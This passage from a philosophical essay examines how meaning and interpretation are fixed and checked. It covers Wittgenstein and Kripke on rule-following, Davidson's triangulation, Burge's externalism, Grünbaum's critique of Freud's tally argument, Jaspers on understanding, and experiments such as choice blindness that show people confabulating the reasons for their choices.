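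Wittgenstein went on to give "S" a use. Suppose the man discovers that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising. But anyone can learn this use of "S", and it no longer matters whether he has recognised some private quality correctly.

The argument, if it works, shows that a word needs a standard of correctness beyond the speaker's impression that he is using it correctly, but it doesn't follow that other people must supply that standard. Wittgenstein imagined people who speak only in monologue, and said that an explorer who watched and listened to them might manage to translate their language. On the encyclopedia's reading, a language has to be something others could learn, even if no one does. Other commentators, such as Norman Malcolm, thought that Wittgenstein required an actual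 community, and Wittgenstein did write that communication depends on people agreeing in their judgments.

### 68 + 57

The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed how far the problem of the diary might spread in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a clerk has never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the clerk has always meant a different function, "quus". It works like this:

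x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the clerk's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic's suggestion is crazy, as Kripke admitted, but the clerk ought to be able to say what makes it false. He might recall a rule he learned at school, such as counting out two heaps of stones and then counting them together. The sceptic will reply that by "counting" the clerk meant something that also gives a different result from ordinary counting when the heaps are large. A picture in the clerk's mind or a feeling of confidence doesn't help either, since it can fit more than one rule.

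Perhaps the clerk means plus because he is disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three difficulties for this answer. First, some numbers are so large that he would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to add them, and a version of quus could differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, he may be disposed to make mistakes. If he always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and this must count as correct if his dispositions determine what he means. Third, his dispositions concern what he will say, while the meaning of "plus" seems to determine what he should say.

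The British philosopher Simon Blackburn answered the difficulty about large numbers by arguing that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be the same glass on another planet, but the clerk would need an enormously larger brain to add enormous numbers. With such a brain he might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say he has that ability now.

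In Kripke's solution, no fact about the clerk alone makes it true that he means plus, but other people may properly say that he does if his answers agree with theirs often enough. Saying so is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count as he does.

But all the people who have ever lived have, between them, also added only finitely many numbers. If the clerk's past answers can't distinguish plus from quus, the community's past answers can't distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for numbers nobody has reached. Other people can tell the clerk that he disagrees with them, but they can't supply the missing fact about what all of them mean. Kripke's puzzle, if nobody can solve it, therefore threatens shared meanings as much as private ones, and it gives little reason to think that meaning comes from a community.

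Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein is also in dispute. Verheggen writes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that commentators rejected it almost unanimously, and that Kripke neither claimed it was accurate nor endorsed the views he developed. Wittgenstein states the paradox that any course of action can fit a rule on some interpretation, but immediately says that it rests on a misunderstanding. John McDowell took the misunderstanding to be the idea that a person must always interpret a rule before following it. On his view, a clerk trained in arithmetic can add without first interpreting a rule. This seems right about how adding feels, but it leaves open what makes the clerk's training a training in plus.

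### Someone alone from birth

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in *Can There Be a Private Language?* (1954) that a person who grew up entirely alone could invent a language. Wittgenstein had contrasted remembering a railway timetable with looking at a real one. Ayer answered that someone who looks at the real timetable still has to trust his eyesight and recognise the figures. Every check ends with something a person simply recognises, even when he asks someone else, because he must recognise that person's words too.

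Blackburn also defended the solitary rule-follower, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984). Suppose a woman who has always lived alone on an island scratches a cross beside pools that make her ill and a circle beside those that don't. One day she confuses the two marks, drinks at a pool with a cross, and falls ill. She looks at the mark again and remembers what she used it for. She made a mistake and corrected it, although nobody else has ever seen the marks.

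Someone might object that her illness doesn't prove she misread the cross, because the water could have changed, or the cross might always have meant "bad until the next full moon". A village that shared the marks would face the same doubts, so if they rule out meaning in her case, they also rule it out for the village.

The island woman differs from the man with the diary because her marks have a use in a world that doesn't depend on her impressions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore finds nothing in Wittgenstein's central argument that rules out a case like hers. It adds that language could still be essentially social in a looser sense, as chess is essentially a game for two even though someone can play against himself. That seems a fair description of language, but this looser claim doesn't imply that every speaker needs other people.

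### Davidson's triangle

The bidder sees the clock and thinks about it. Light from a lamp reflects off the dial into his eyes, and his retinas send signals to his brain. All these events help cause his thought, so why is it about the clock rather than the light or the pattern on his retinas? Davidson, who had argued that reasons are causes, took up this question in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991).

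Davidson answered that a second creature is needed. The bidder's friend is standing beside him. The light reaching her eyes differs from the light reaching his, and so do the patterns on their retinas, but the chains of causes leading to the two of them meet at the clock. Each also notices how the other responds to it. Davidson called this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of finding how far away something is by sighting it from two places. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a summary in which Davidson insists that the exchange "bestows a content on language" and is not merely a way for one person to grasp a meaning that already exists.

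Davidson also wanted the triangle to explain how people come to understand that beliefs can be false, which he thought they must understand to have beliefs at all. If the bidder says "clock" and his friend, looking at the same object, says "barometer", their disagreement gives them both a use for the idea that one of them is wrong about something that exists whatever they believe. Davidson thought this required language. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, explains that for Davidson, knowledge of one's own mind, knowledge of other minds and knowledge of the world all depend on one another, and none comes first.

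The argument about causes is weaker than it looks. The two friends' responses have the clock as a shared cause, but they also share the lamp, the front surface of the clock, and the porter who carried it in. Davidson could say that the friends respond alike to clocks under different lamps and with different porters, which narrows the choice, but one person could make those comparisons alone. That person could also reach the same object by different routes, by looking at the clock from the door, then from the window, and touching it.

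The argument about error faces a similar reply. If a man reaches for a brass handle and finds that it is only painted on, he learns that he was wrong without anyone telling him. Davidson would say that being surprised isn't the same as having the thought "I was mistaken". He may be right, but then he has to show why a disagreement with someone else can lead to that thought when a lone person's surprise never can.

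Verheggen defends a version of the argument in which only linguistic exchange with another person can make someone aware that they might be mistaken. She also distinguishes two ways a language could be social. A speaker might have to mean what the members of some community mean, or might only need to have used some of their words to communicate with others. Davidson's argument supports at most the second requirement, which two castaways could meet with words nobody else has ever used. The communication can also be in the past, so if the argument is sound, a sailor who learned to talk at home and now lives alone can still have thoughts.

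### Content from causes and functions

Some philosophers answer Davidson's question about the chain of causes without bringing in a second creature. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor considered someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". Both cows and horses can cause this thought, so a causal theory of meaning needs to explain why it is about horses and false of the cow. Fodor's answer, which he developed most fully in *A Theory of Content* (1990), was that cows cause the thought only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would too, but horses would still cause it even if nobody ever again mistook a cow for a horse.

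Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, explained a state's meaning by what the state is for. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong because its job is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. An engineer gave the gauge that job, but Dretske thought learning could give jobs to states in an animal's brain. If a bird eats a bitter butterfly and gets sick, and a brain state that indicates such butterflies then comes to control what it eats, the state has acquired the job of indicating them. Because the bird can learn this with no one else around, the state's job doesn't depend on other people.

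Ruth Millikan appealed to evolution to explain meaning. When a fly passes a frog, something happens in the frog's brain that makes it shoot out its tongue. This mechanism survived because it got flies into the stomachs of the frog's ancestors. On her account, the brain state is therefore about the fly, which provided the food, and not about the pattern on the retina.

Millikan also used this approach against Kripke, in a paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning an amount that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Millikan invented a "quoverfly" rule that gives the same turn at every speed any male has ever met, but a different turn at some other speed. She argued that the ordinary rule, not the quoverfly rule, explains why the ancestors of today's males caught their mates. So the male's mechanism has the function of following the ordinary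 rule, even at speeds no hoverfly has met.

The main difficulty is that a brain state's function may not determine a single content. Frogs snap at small lead pellets as well as flies. The frog's brain state could mean that a fly is there, that food is there, or that something small and dark is moving, and each reading would explain well enough why frogs with this mechanism ate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the sceptic's argument as an attack on causal theories generally, and Millikan's answer depends on an assumption about which of several rules explains the ancestors' success. It is also a large step from explaining the behaviour of hoverflies to explaining what people mean by "plus".

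Davidson would not count the frog's state as a thought, since the frog has no idea that it could be wrong. In an earlier paper he discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks at the wrong tree, and he denied that the dog falsely believes the cat is up there. This seems too strict, because the dog ran to that tree and might well run to the other one if the cat moved. Theories of function may not explain all human thought, but they show how a creature that had never communicated could have a state that is about something and wrong about it.

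### Deaf children who invent their own signs

It would be unethical to raise a child alone to see whether it would invent a language, but the American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues studied a less extreme case in deaf children. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some of these children are too deaf to pick up speech and are not exposed to a sign language in their early years. They make up gestures to communicate at home, which researchers call home sign.

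The researchers filmed such children at home as they played with toys and looked at pictures. They recorded each gesture and what it seemed to refer to, and compared the children's gestures with those their mothers made while talking. In a 1998 study, Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four children in the United States with four in Taiwan, where mothers gesture differently as they speak.

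The children strung gestures together in a regular order, usually naming the thing affected before the action. A child might point at a grape and then make an eating gesture. They consistently left out some parts of a sentence more often than others, and they joined several statements into one string. In these respects the American and Taiwanese children were more like each other than like their own mothers, who mostly made single gestures as they spoke. The children probably got the idea of gesturing, and some individual gestures, from the hearing people around them, but they seem to have created the structure themselves.

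Goldin-Meadow also reported that one American boy gestured to himself. While copying a model made of blocks, he traced an arc in the air for the block he needed next. When the experimenter offered him a block of that shape, he ignored her.

This is good evidence that children don't need a ready-made language to produce something much like one. It also counts against the view that every first speaker has to mean what the members of an existing community already mean, since nobody was using these systems before the children did. But it does not show that meaning can arise without other people. The children signed to their families, who looked where they pointed and fetched what they asked for. So they had everything Davidson requires, and by the time the boy gestured to himself, he had spent years gesturing to others. The children also shared their families' customs, such as meals and games.

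A child alone on an island who made up her own signs would test Davidson's view. But a follower of Davidson could still deny that the signs meant anything, and film of her making them would not settle the question.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in 1975 whether two people who are alike inside could mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes his example, which is set in 1750. A remote planet, Twin Earth, is exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there drink and call "water" is a different substance that looks and tastes the same. No one on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam held that a man on Earth who says "water" nevertheless refers to H2O, while his double on Twin Earth refers to the other liquid. The two men can't be exact duplicates,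 because human bodies contain water, but the example would work as well with a metal that neither has in his body.

Putnam's example is about what words refer to. Burge (1982) argued in *Other Bodies* that the two men's thoughts differ too. The man on Earth may believe that water puts out fires, but his double has no such belief about water because he has never come across any. In Burge's view, a person's mental states depend on his physical environment, or on how others in his community specify it.

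The two planets in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment differ only in a liquid, and the argument would work equally well with a hermit on each, drinking from his own stream. So Twin Earth shows at most that meaning depends on the environment. Another of Putnam's examples does involve other people. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could.

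Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, built a more general argument on this kind of reliance. In his example, a man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also fears it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

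Now suppose that the same man had lived the same life, described physically, up to the moment when he spoke to the doctor, with the same diseases, aches and brain events, hearing and saying the same sounds. But the people around him, including doctors and dictionary writers, use "arthritis" for various rheumatic complaints, including the one in his thigh. Burge argued that this man has no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knows means arthritis and it is hard to see where he could have got the idea. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true. The contents of his thoughts therefore differ between the two cases, even though everything inside him is the same.

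Burge's conclusion doesn't depend on the conversation with the doctor. The man already had his belief about arthritis when he arrived, and Burge remarks that the man could have dropped dead as he spoke. The belief doesn't seem to require other living speakers either. If everyone else who spoke his language had died the night before, his fear in the morning would still have been about arthritis. Its content depends on the usage of the people from whom he learned the word and to whom he would defer, who may be dead. The argument doesn't cover a person who never had a community, so it gives no reason to think that such a person would have no thoughts.

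### How much stays inside

One reply to Burge is that the man has his own idea, which covers complaints of the thigh as well as the joints, and has picked the wrong word for it. His belief would then be the same in both communities. But someone with his own idea would probably tell the doctor that he was still right about his thigh and had only used the wrong word. Burge's patient instead gives up his opinion, which suggests that he had been trying to think about arthritis, even without knowing exactly what it is.

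McKinsey argued that Burge's example doesn't support the usual conclusion that every ascription of a belief depends on the believer's social surroundings, and that what it does show isn't a serious problem for individualists about the mind. Many individualists distinguish wide content, which depends on the surroundings, from narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the person. The patient and his double both think that the thing that hurts their wrists has reached their thighs, and this seems to explain why both go to the doctor. But narrow content is hard to state, because the words anyone would use to state it have wide content themselves, including "wrist" and "doctor", which the man also learned from other people.

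Still, some of the man's mental life seems to stay the same. Burge himself stipulates that the man has the same pains and images in both communities. His argument applies to thoughts whose content a person can only partly explain, and most people have many such thoughts.

Suppose the bidder believes his clock is an antique, and it is eighty years old. In his country, dealers call something an antique only if it is over a hundred years old, and he would accept this if someone told him. In another country, they use the word for anything over fifty. If he had grown up there with exactly the same brain and experiences, he would have had a true belief instead of a false one. A complete record of his brain would be the same in both cases, so no one could work out from it alone which of the two beliefs he had.

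It doesn't follow that his thoughts are outside him. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, explains that content can be in the head even though external reality partly determines which content it is. Davidson made a similar point with sunburn, which is on the skin, although a burn from a lamp could look the same and not be sunburn. A complete record of the bidder's brain might be enough when combined with the right facts about where he learned his words and what he has dealt with. Someone could find out those facts without talking to him.

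## How an interpretation can be shown to be wrong

An interpreter who has found out where the bidder learned his words still has to combine that with everything else she knows into an account of what he thinks. Her account may fit every fact she has and still be false. A physicist in this position can run another experiment, but philosophers disagree about whether an interpreter has any comparable check.

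### The hermeneutic circle

Dilthey noticed that a reader understands a text's parts through the whole and the whole through its parts, which philosophers call the hermeneutic circle. Suppose the bidder writes to two cousins about the clock: "It went for more than it should have." One cousin, who thinks he is careful with money, reads this as regret. The other, who thinks he is vain about winning, reads it as a boast. Each can then cite the sentence as further evidence of the bidder's character and read the next sentence accordingly.

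The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a picture of knowledge as a building, in which each floor rests on the one below and the foundations need no support. An interpreter has no such foundations and can only go back and revise her starting assumptions. Dilthey knew that this might seem to allow any reading of a text. He wanted the theory of interpretation to defend the validity of interpretation against "romantic caprice and skeptical subjectivity". Habermas, in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), conceded that the circle does not satisfy formal logic, but thought the same was true of induction, the inference from observed cases to a general rule.

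Crosswords are circular in a similar way, since each answer supports the answers that cross it, yet people still solve them. But a solver can fill a corner with wrong words that happen to fit together, and she finds out only when she reaches a clue whose answer won't go in. Likewise, an interpreter is more likely to discover a mistake if she keeps getting new evidence and is willing to admit when some of it doesn't fit.

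### Freud's patients

Philosophers have argued most about how to show that an interpretation is wrong in the case of Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis, because an analyst interprets what a patient says and also claims to find out what made him ill. Trotter (2016) describes the method in *The Debate Between Grünbaum and Ricœur*. The patient lies on a couch and says whatever comes to mind, however silly. The analyst listens to the remarks, and to the gaps in them, for signs of wishes and memories that the patient has repressed, or kept out of his own awareness.

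The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper noticed that friends who admired Freud found support for him everywhere. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, quotes his complaint about an "incessant stream of confirmations". Einstein had predicted that starlight would bend near the sun, and astronomers could have found that it didn't. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict Freud's theory in this way. Another critic, Frank Cioffi, accused Freud of starting with the hidden wish his theory required, then working back and forth between the wish and the symptom until he had built "persuasive but spurious links" between them. If Cioffi was right, Freud made the parts of his interpretation fit together without checking them against the evidence.

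Habermas thought Freud had misunderstood his own work when he called it a natural science. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* quotes Habermas's description of psychoanalysis as a science of "methodical self-reflection". On this view, the analyst offers the patient a draft of his life story with the missing parts filled in. The patient confirms the draft if he comes to recognise himself in it and can carry on telling the story himself. A single "yes" isn't enough, because he may only want to please the analyst, and a "no" may mean only that the truth is painful.

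Habermas also thought that ordinary scientific tests did not apply to psychoanalysis, because a repressed wish stops affecting a patient once he understands it, whereas understanding a law of nature does not stop it from operating. The American philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum replied that this confuses removing a cause with ending a causal connection. If a man's rash clears up when he stops eating shellfish, he has removed the cause, but shellfish would still give him a rash. Likewise, a patient who recovers by ending a repression has removed a cause, but the claim that repression produced his symptom is still a causal claim.

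The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur defended a view close to Habermas's. In *Freud and Philosophy* (1965) he wrote that, strictly speaking, psychoanalysis has no facts, because the analyst interprets rather than observes. According to Trotter, twelve years later he had changed his mind and gave four criteria for a psychoanalytic fact. The patient must be able to put it into words. It must also come up between the patient and the analyst, with whom the patient replays old relationships. It must belong to what Freud called "psychical reality", so a childhood scene may count even if it never took place. It must also have a place in a story the patient can tell about his life. Ricoeur had also come to think that comparing a patient to a text could mislead, because the analyst is trying to cure the patient as well as read him.

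The criterion of psychical reality causes the most trouble. A man who only imagined that his father beat him may be as frightened as a man whose father did, and an analyst may be able to help either man without knowing whether the beating happened. But the patient and his father would presumably like to know. And if the analyst says that imagining the beating caused the fear, she is still making a causal claim, which could be false.

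### The tally argument

In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), Grünbaum argued that Freud made causal claims and that readers should hold him to the usual standards for them. As Von Eckardt reconstructs it, part of his reasoning is that people should judge a body of work by its author's own standards unless they have a compelling reason not to, that Freud thought he was doing science, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to judge him differently. The appeal to Freud's intentions seems unnecessary, because an analyst who says that a repressed wish caused a man's cough needs evidence that it did, whether or not she considers her work a science.

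Grünbaum rejected Popper's view that Freud's theories could not be tested. For example, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire, and Grünbaum argued that if this were true, paranoia should become rarer where people stop condemning homosexuality. He objected to the evidence gathered in analytic sessions. A patient soon notices which remarks interest his analyst, and may produce more of them without meaning to. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum wrote that what passes for self-discovery reflects "the patient's conversion to the therapist's interpretation". If so, the patient's recognition, which Habermas relied on, could follow a false interpretation as easily as a true one.

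Freud knew about this danger, which he and his critics called suggestion. Grünbaum found an answer to it in a lecture of 1917, where Freud said that a patient overcomes his conflicts only if what the analyst tells him tallies with something real in him. Grünbaum named this the tally argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
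2. A patient needs this insight to make a lasting recovery.
3. Some patients have made a lasting recovery in psychoanalysis.

Therefore these patients gained correct insight, and the interpretations that gave it to them were true.

An analyst could talk a patient into believing something false, but by premise 2 the false belief would not cure him. Premise 1 rules out the possibility that the patient found the truth by himself while his analyst was wrong.

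Grünbaum thought the argument was clever but that premise 2 was false, and he held that Freud later gave up the premise. Some neurotic patients recover without any treatment, and others recover with therapies that offer no insight into repressed wishes. A patient in analysis might improve because an attentive person listens to him several times a week, or because he expects to get better. If something other than insight explains the recoveries, they don't support Freud's theory. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* calls this the classic charge against Freud.

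Even if all three premises were true, the argument would not show an analyst which of her interpretations had given a patient the necessary insight. She may offer him several hundred over four years, and his recovery would show only that some of them had.

Grünbaum also had an objection that does not depend on suggestion. Suppose a patient truthfully remembers that a boy in a green jersey used to beat him at marbles, and he now can't bear to lose an auction to a man in a green coat. The two episodes share a theme, but to show that the first helped cause the second, someone would have to find out, for example, whether people who often lost games as children overbid more often than people who didn't. An analyst who sees only her own patients can't make that comparison. In their obituary of Grünbaum, Carrier and Wolters (2019) describe this need for data from outside the clinic as his main claim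 about Freud.

### Replies to Grünbaum

Some critics say that Grünbaum attacked an argument Freud hardly used. Derksen, in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, thinks that the argument does not have the crucial role Grünbaum gave it, and that it is so weak that a modern evangelist, who can also point to changed lives, could use it just as well. Other critics point out that Freud cited many kinds of evidence besides cures, including dreams and slips of the tongue. The critics may well be right about Freud, but without the argument he has no answer to the charge of suggestion, unless the other evidence supplies one. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum said that the core of his book was in any case the failure of Freud's actual arguments and evidence to support the theory of repression.

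Freud's late paper on constructions in analysis suggests a better answer. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts from Must Read Books & Articles on Mental Health Topics*, he compares the analyst to an archaeologist, who often reaches only a probable reconstruction because some pieces are lost for good. Freud thought the analyst was luckier, because in the mind "all of the essentials are preserved". He gave little weight to a patient's bare "yes" and more to new memories that completed the analyst's account. This sensible rule partly meets Popper's complaint, but a patient's memories, unlike a broken pot, may change to suit the analyst's theory.

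Trotter defends Ricoeur by arguing that Grünbaum neglects speech, the only medium in which analysts work. Yet he allows that a patient's reports might count as indirect observation, which makes analysis sound more like other sciences than Ricoeur wanted. According to Lacour, in *Adolf Grünbaum critique de Ricœur*, Ricoeur responded to Grünbaum's book with only one remark in a late text, where he mistakenly gave Grünbaum's first name as Arnold.

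Thomas Nagel defended Freud differently, arguing that Freud extended the kind of explanation people give of one another every day. If everyday explanations can be reasonable without controlled studies, perhaps Freud's can be too. But this comparison supports Freud's explanations only where they can be checked in similar ways. A friend who says that the bidder was jealous can watch what he does at the next sale, and he can tell her she is wrong without her treating his denial as a symptom.

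### Jaspers and the limits of understanding

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers had criticised Freud on different grounds. In *General Psychopathology* (1913), he distinguished developments in a patient's mind that others can understand from those they can only explain. He took the idea of understanding from Dilthey, though Ghaemi thinks Jaspers used it somewhat incorrectly because he hadn't seen all of Dilthey's unpublished work.

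Hoerl (2013) sets out the distinction between understanding and explaining in *Jaspers on explaining and understanding in psychiatry*. When someone cheats a man and he grows suspicious, we see at once how the suspicion arose from the cheating, without needing to have counted cases. But a doctor learns only from repeated observation that a certain brain disease causes dementia, and nothing about the disease makes the dementia seem fitting.

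Jaspers warned that this sense of obviousness is not proof, much as Hempel later said of empathy. His example was Friedrich Nietzsche's account of how Christian morality arose from the resentment of the weak. Readers find the psychology convincing, but Christianity may have begun in some other way. Jaspers also considered the idea that gloomy autumn weather drives people to suicide. The connection seems easy to understand, yet suicides peaked in spring. Jaspers rightly said that the figures don't rule out the connection in a particular case, but they should make an interpreter slower to assume it. He gave little help in deciding whether autumn weather drove a particular person to suicide.

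Jaspers accused Freud of mistaking meaningful connections for causal ones. But if a meaningful connection isn't causal, it is hard to see how it differs from the shared theme of the green jersey and the green coat. Hoerl therefore suggests that Jaspers was contrasting two sorts of causal claim: that being cheated made this man suspicious, and that events of one type generally lead to events of another. This reading makes better sense of Jaspers, and it implies that someone who understands a development is making a causal claim about it, which could be false.

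Jaspers's best-known claim is that nobody can understand certain delusions in schizophrenia. Samei Huda (2019) explains in a blog post that Jaspers meant "primary" delusions, which come from a change in the patient's whole awareness of the world, which other people don't share. A severely depressed woman who thinks she has ruined her family has a "delusion-like idea" instead, because her belief develops understandably from her mood. Jaspers was especially struck by patients who say that someone else puts thoughts into their heads. *Expanding the domain of the understandable in psychiatric illness* quotes his remark that the search for causes has no limit, but "with understanding, there are limits everywhere".

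That article also challenges Jaspers, arguing that knowledge of the brain can help people understand some of what he thought they could only explain. Dopamine, for example, helps to mark things as important. If that system misfires, a parked car or a stranger's cough may seem unusually significant. Someone who knows this causal explanation can begin to imagine why a patient looks for a message in such things, an understanding she couldn't reach by empathy alone.

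Jaspers could answer that if someone understands a delusion, it wasn't a primary one. He seems to have defined primary delusions partly as ones nobody can understand. But then no case could count against his claim that they can't be understood. Popper made the same complaint about Freud.

### Two readings of one bid

At an auction, a stranger raises his hand at nine hundred pounds for a small seascape. He may love the painting. Or he may be a friend of the seller, bidding only to push up the price. A film of that moment would fit both readings equally well, and so would his racing heart. Later facts could separate them:

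| Where the fact comes from | He loves the painting | He is bidding for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | He asks a restorer whether sunlight would damage it | A porter hears the seller tell him to stop at a thousand |
| Conduct | He wins it, and hangs it where he can see it from his desk | He looks appalled when the other bidder drops out |
| Records | He pays the invoice and insures the painting | The ledger shows bids on thirty of this seller's lots, and two wins that he never paid for |

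None of these facts is conclusive. An accomplice could talk to a restorer too, and a man who loves the painting may look appalled at how much he has just spent. The records are harder to fake afterwards, but someone has to interpret them. A payment from the seller might be a bribe or the return of a loan, and even the ledger's count of his bids depends on the clerk's judgement of which gestures were bids, as Taylor's argument about votes would suggest. The readings are also compatible, since a man might love a painting and be doing its owner a favour.

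Still, the facts taken together could make one interpretation very hard to believe. If he bid on thirty lots from one seller and paid for none of them, someone who says he loved the seascape would also have to explain why he bid on the other twenty-nine lots.

### What counts as a check

The ledger helps because nobody wrote it with either reading in mind. An interpretation can be tested against further expressions that are independent of the interpreter, such as a letter the bidder wrote before anyone suspected him. The hermeneutic circle limits this test, because the interpreter has to interpret the new expressions too, and an ingenious one can make nearly anything fit. She can partly guard against this by writing down beforehand what would not fit.

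An interpreter can test her reading by predicting what the person will do. Suppose a man is bidding on a painting, either because he loves it or because he is the seller's friend and wants to push up the price. If the other bidder leaves the room, the man who loves the painting should be pleased to get it cheaply, while the seller's friend should try to get out of the sale. But a failed prediction doesn't always refute a reading, since a man who loves the painting may also try to get out of the sale if he has run out of money. A successful prediction doesn't prove a reading either. Hoerl thinks Jaspers regarded Freud's unconscious wishes as at best like a useful fiction, which might help an analyst predict what patients do without being true of them.

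Independent readers can catch one person's prejudices. If the two cousins swapped the bidder's letters with the names removed, each might find the other's reading less obvious than their own had seemed. Analysts can do something like this for themselves. Tuckett (1994) writes that an analyst who reflects after a session is partly outside the relationship with the patient and can see patterns she missed at the time. She still relies on her own memory of the session. Readers with the same training may agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement between rival schools would be stronger evidence. Jiménez, in *Theoretical plurality and pluralism in psychoanalytic practice*, describes analysts as increasingly diverse in theory, so there are many rivals to consult. If the rivals disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

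Unlike a poem or a ledger, a person can also correct an interpretation. Sauri's (1990) doctoral thesis, *The Production of Psychological Knowledge as Communicative Interaction*, makes agreement with the person studied the criterion of a valid interpretation. But agreement is too unreliable for that role. The seller's friend will deny everything, the bidder was sincerely wrong about his nerves for an afternoon, and a patient may agree with whatever his analyst thinks. Experiments on self-report give further reason for caution.

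A correction is most useful when it includes information the interpreter didn't supply and can check. If the stranger says only "I love the sea", she learns little. But if he says that his father painted the picture and sold it in 1961 to pay a doctor, she can look for a signature on the back.

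## Does conversation reveal experience or alter it?

A signature on the back of a painting can support what a stranger says about his father. It is harder to check what he says about why he bid, or what the bidding was like for him. Psychologists have solved part of this problem by setting up a choice so that they know something about it that the chooser doesn't, then asking him to explain it. Their experiments are also relevant to conversation. When the bidder's friend suggests that his rival made him nervous, and he agrees, she may have helped him remember the sale better, or she may have given him a story that he now mistakes for a memory.

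### Stockings, detergent and a messy crib

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a survey, presented as consumer research, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

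In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Learning the relevant pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

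Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their response, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they arrived at it. Their best evidence came from 152 students who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it gave almost the same answer when asked to predict its effect, which suggests that those who had read it may well have been guessing too.

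The researchers acknowledged several limits. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may have named a real cause, even if the words "ocean" and "moon" also helped. The researchers had not tried coaching people in introspection or stopping them mid-decision. They accepted that people's explanations are sometimes correct, though they thought this was because the real cause happened to be a plausible one.

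*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may notice that she felt each pair of stockings in turn, put off choosing, and settled on the last. But she can't find out by introspection that its place in the row made her choose it. For that, she would have to compare herself with other shoppers, or choose again with the pairs in a different order. This is a good defence of some reports of experience, but it is much weaker as a defence of the reasons people give. Someone who says why she chose the stockings is usually claiming to know what made her choose them, and if Davidson was right, that is a claim about a cause.

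### Reasons for the wrong face

The stocking figures describe a group, so they don't show which shoppers were swayed by the stockings' position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for mistakes in individuals. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

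People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even with every swap that anyone identified afterwards, however doubtfully. Using less similar faces made no difference. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed only about a quarter on the spot. The researchers then described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the swaps. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a detection rate of 27.5% in a second experiment with 80 people.

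People had little trouble explaining choices they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Such features can't have been their reasons for choosing. Others seemed to remember their real choice, and praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many gave reasons that would fit either face, such as that the woman had a nice face. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones.

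Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people also make up reasons for choices they really made. This is worth considering because people's explanations for those choices resembled their explanations for choices they hadn't made. But the resemblance doesn't establish it, since true and invented explanations can sound alike.

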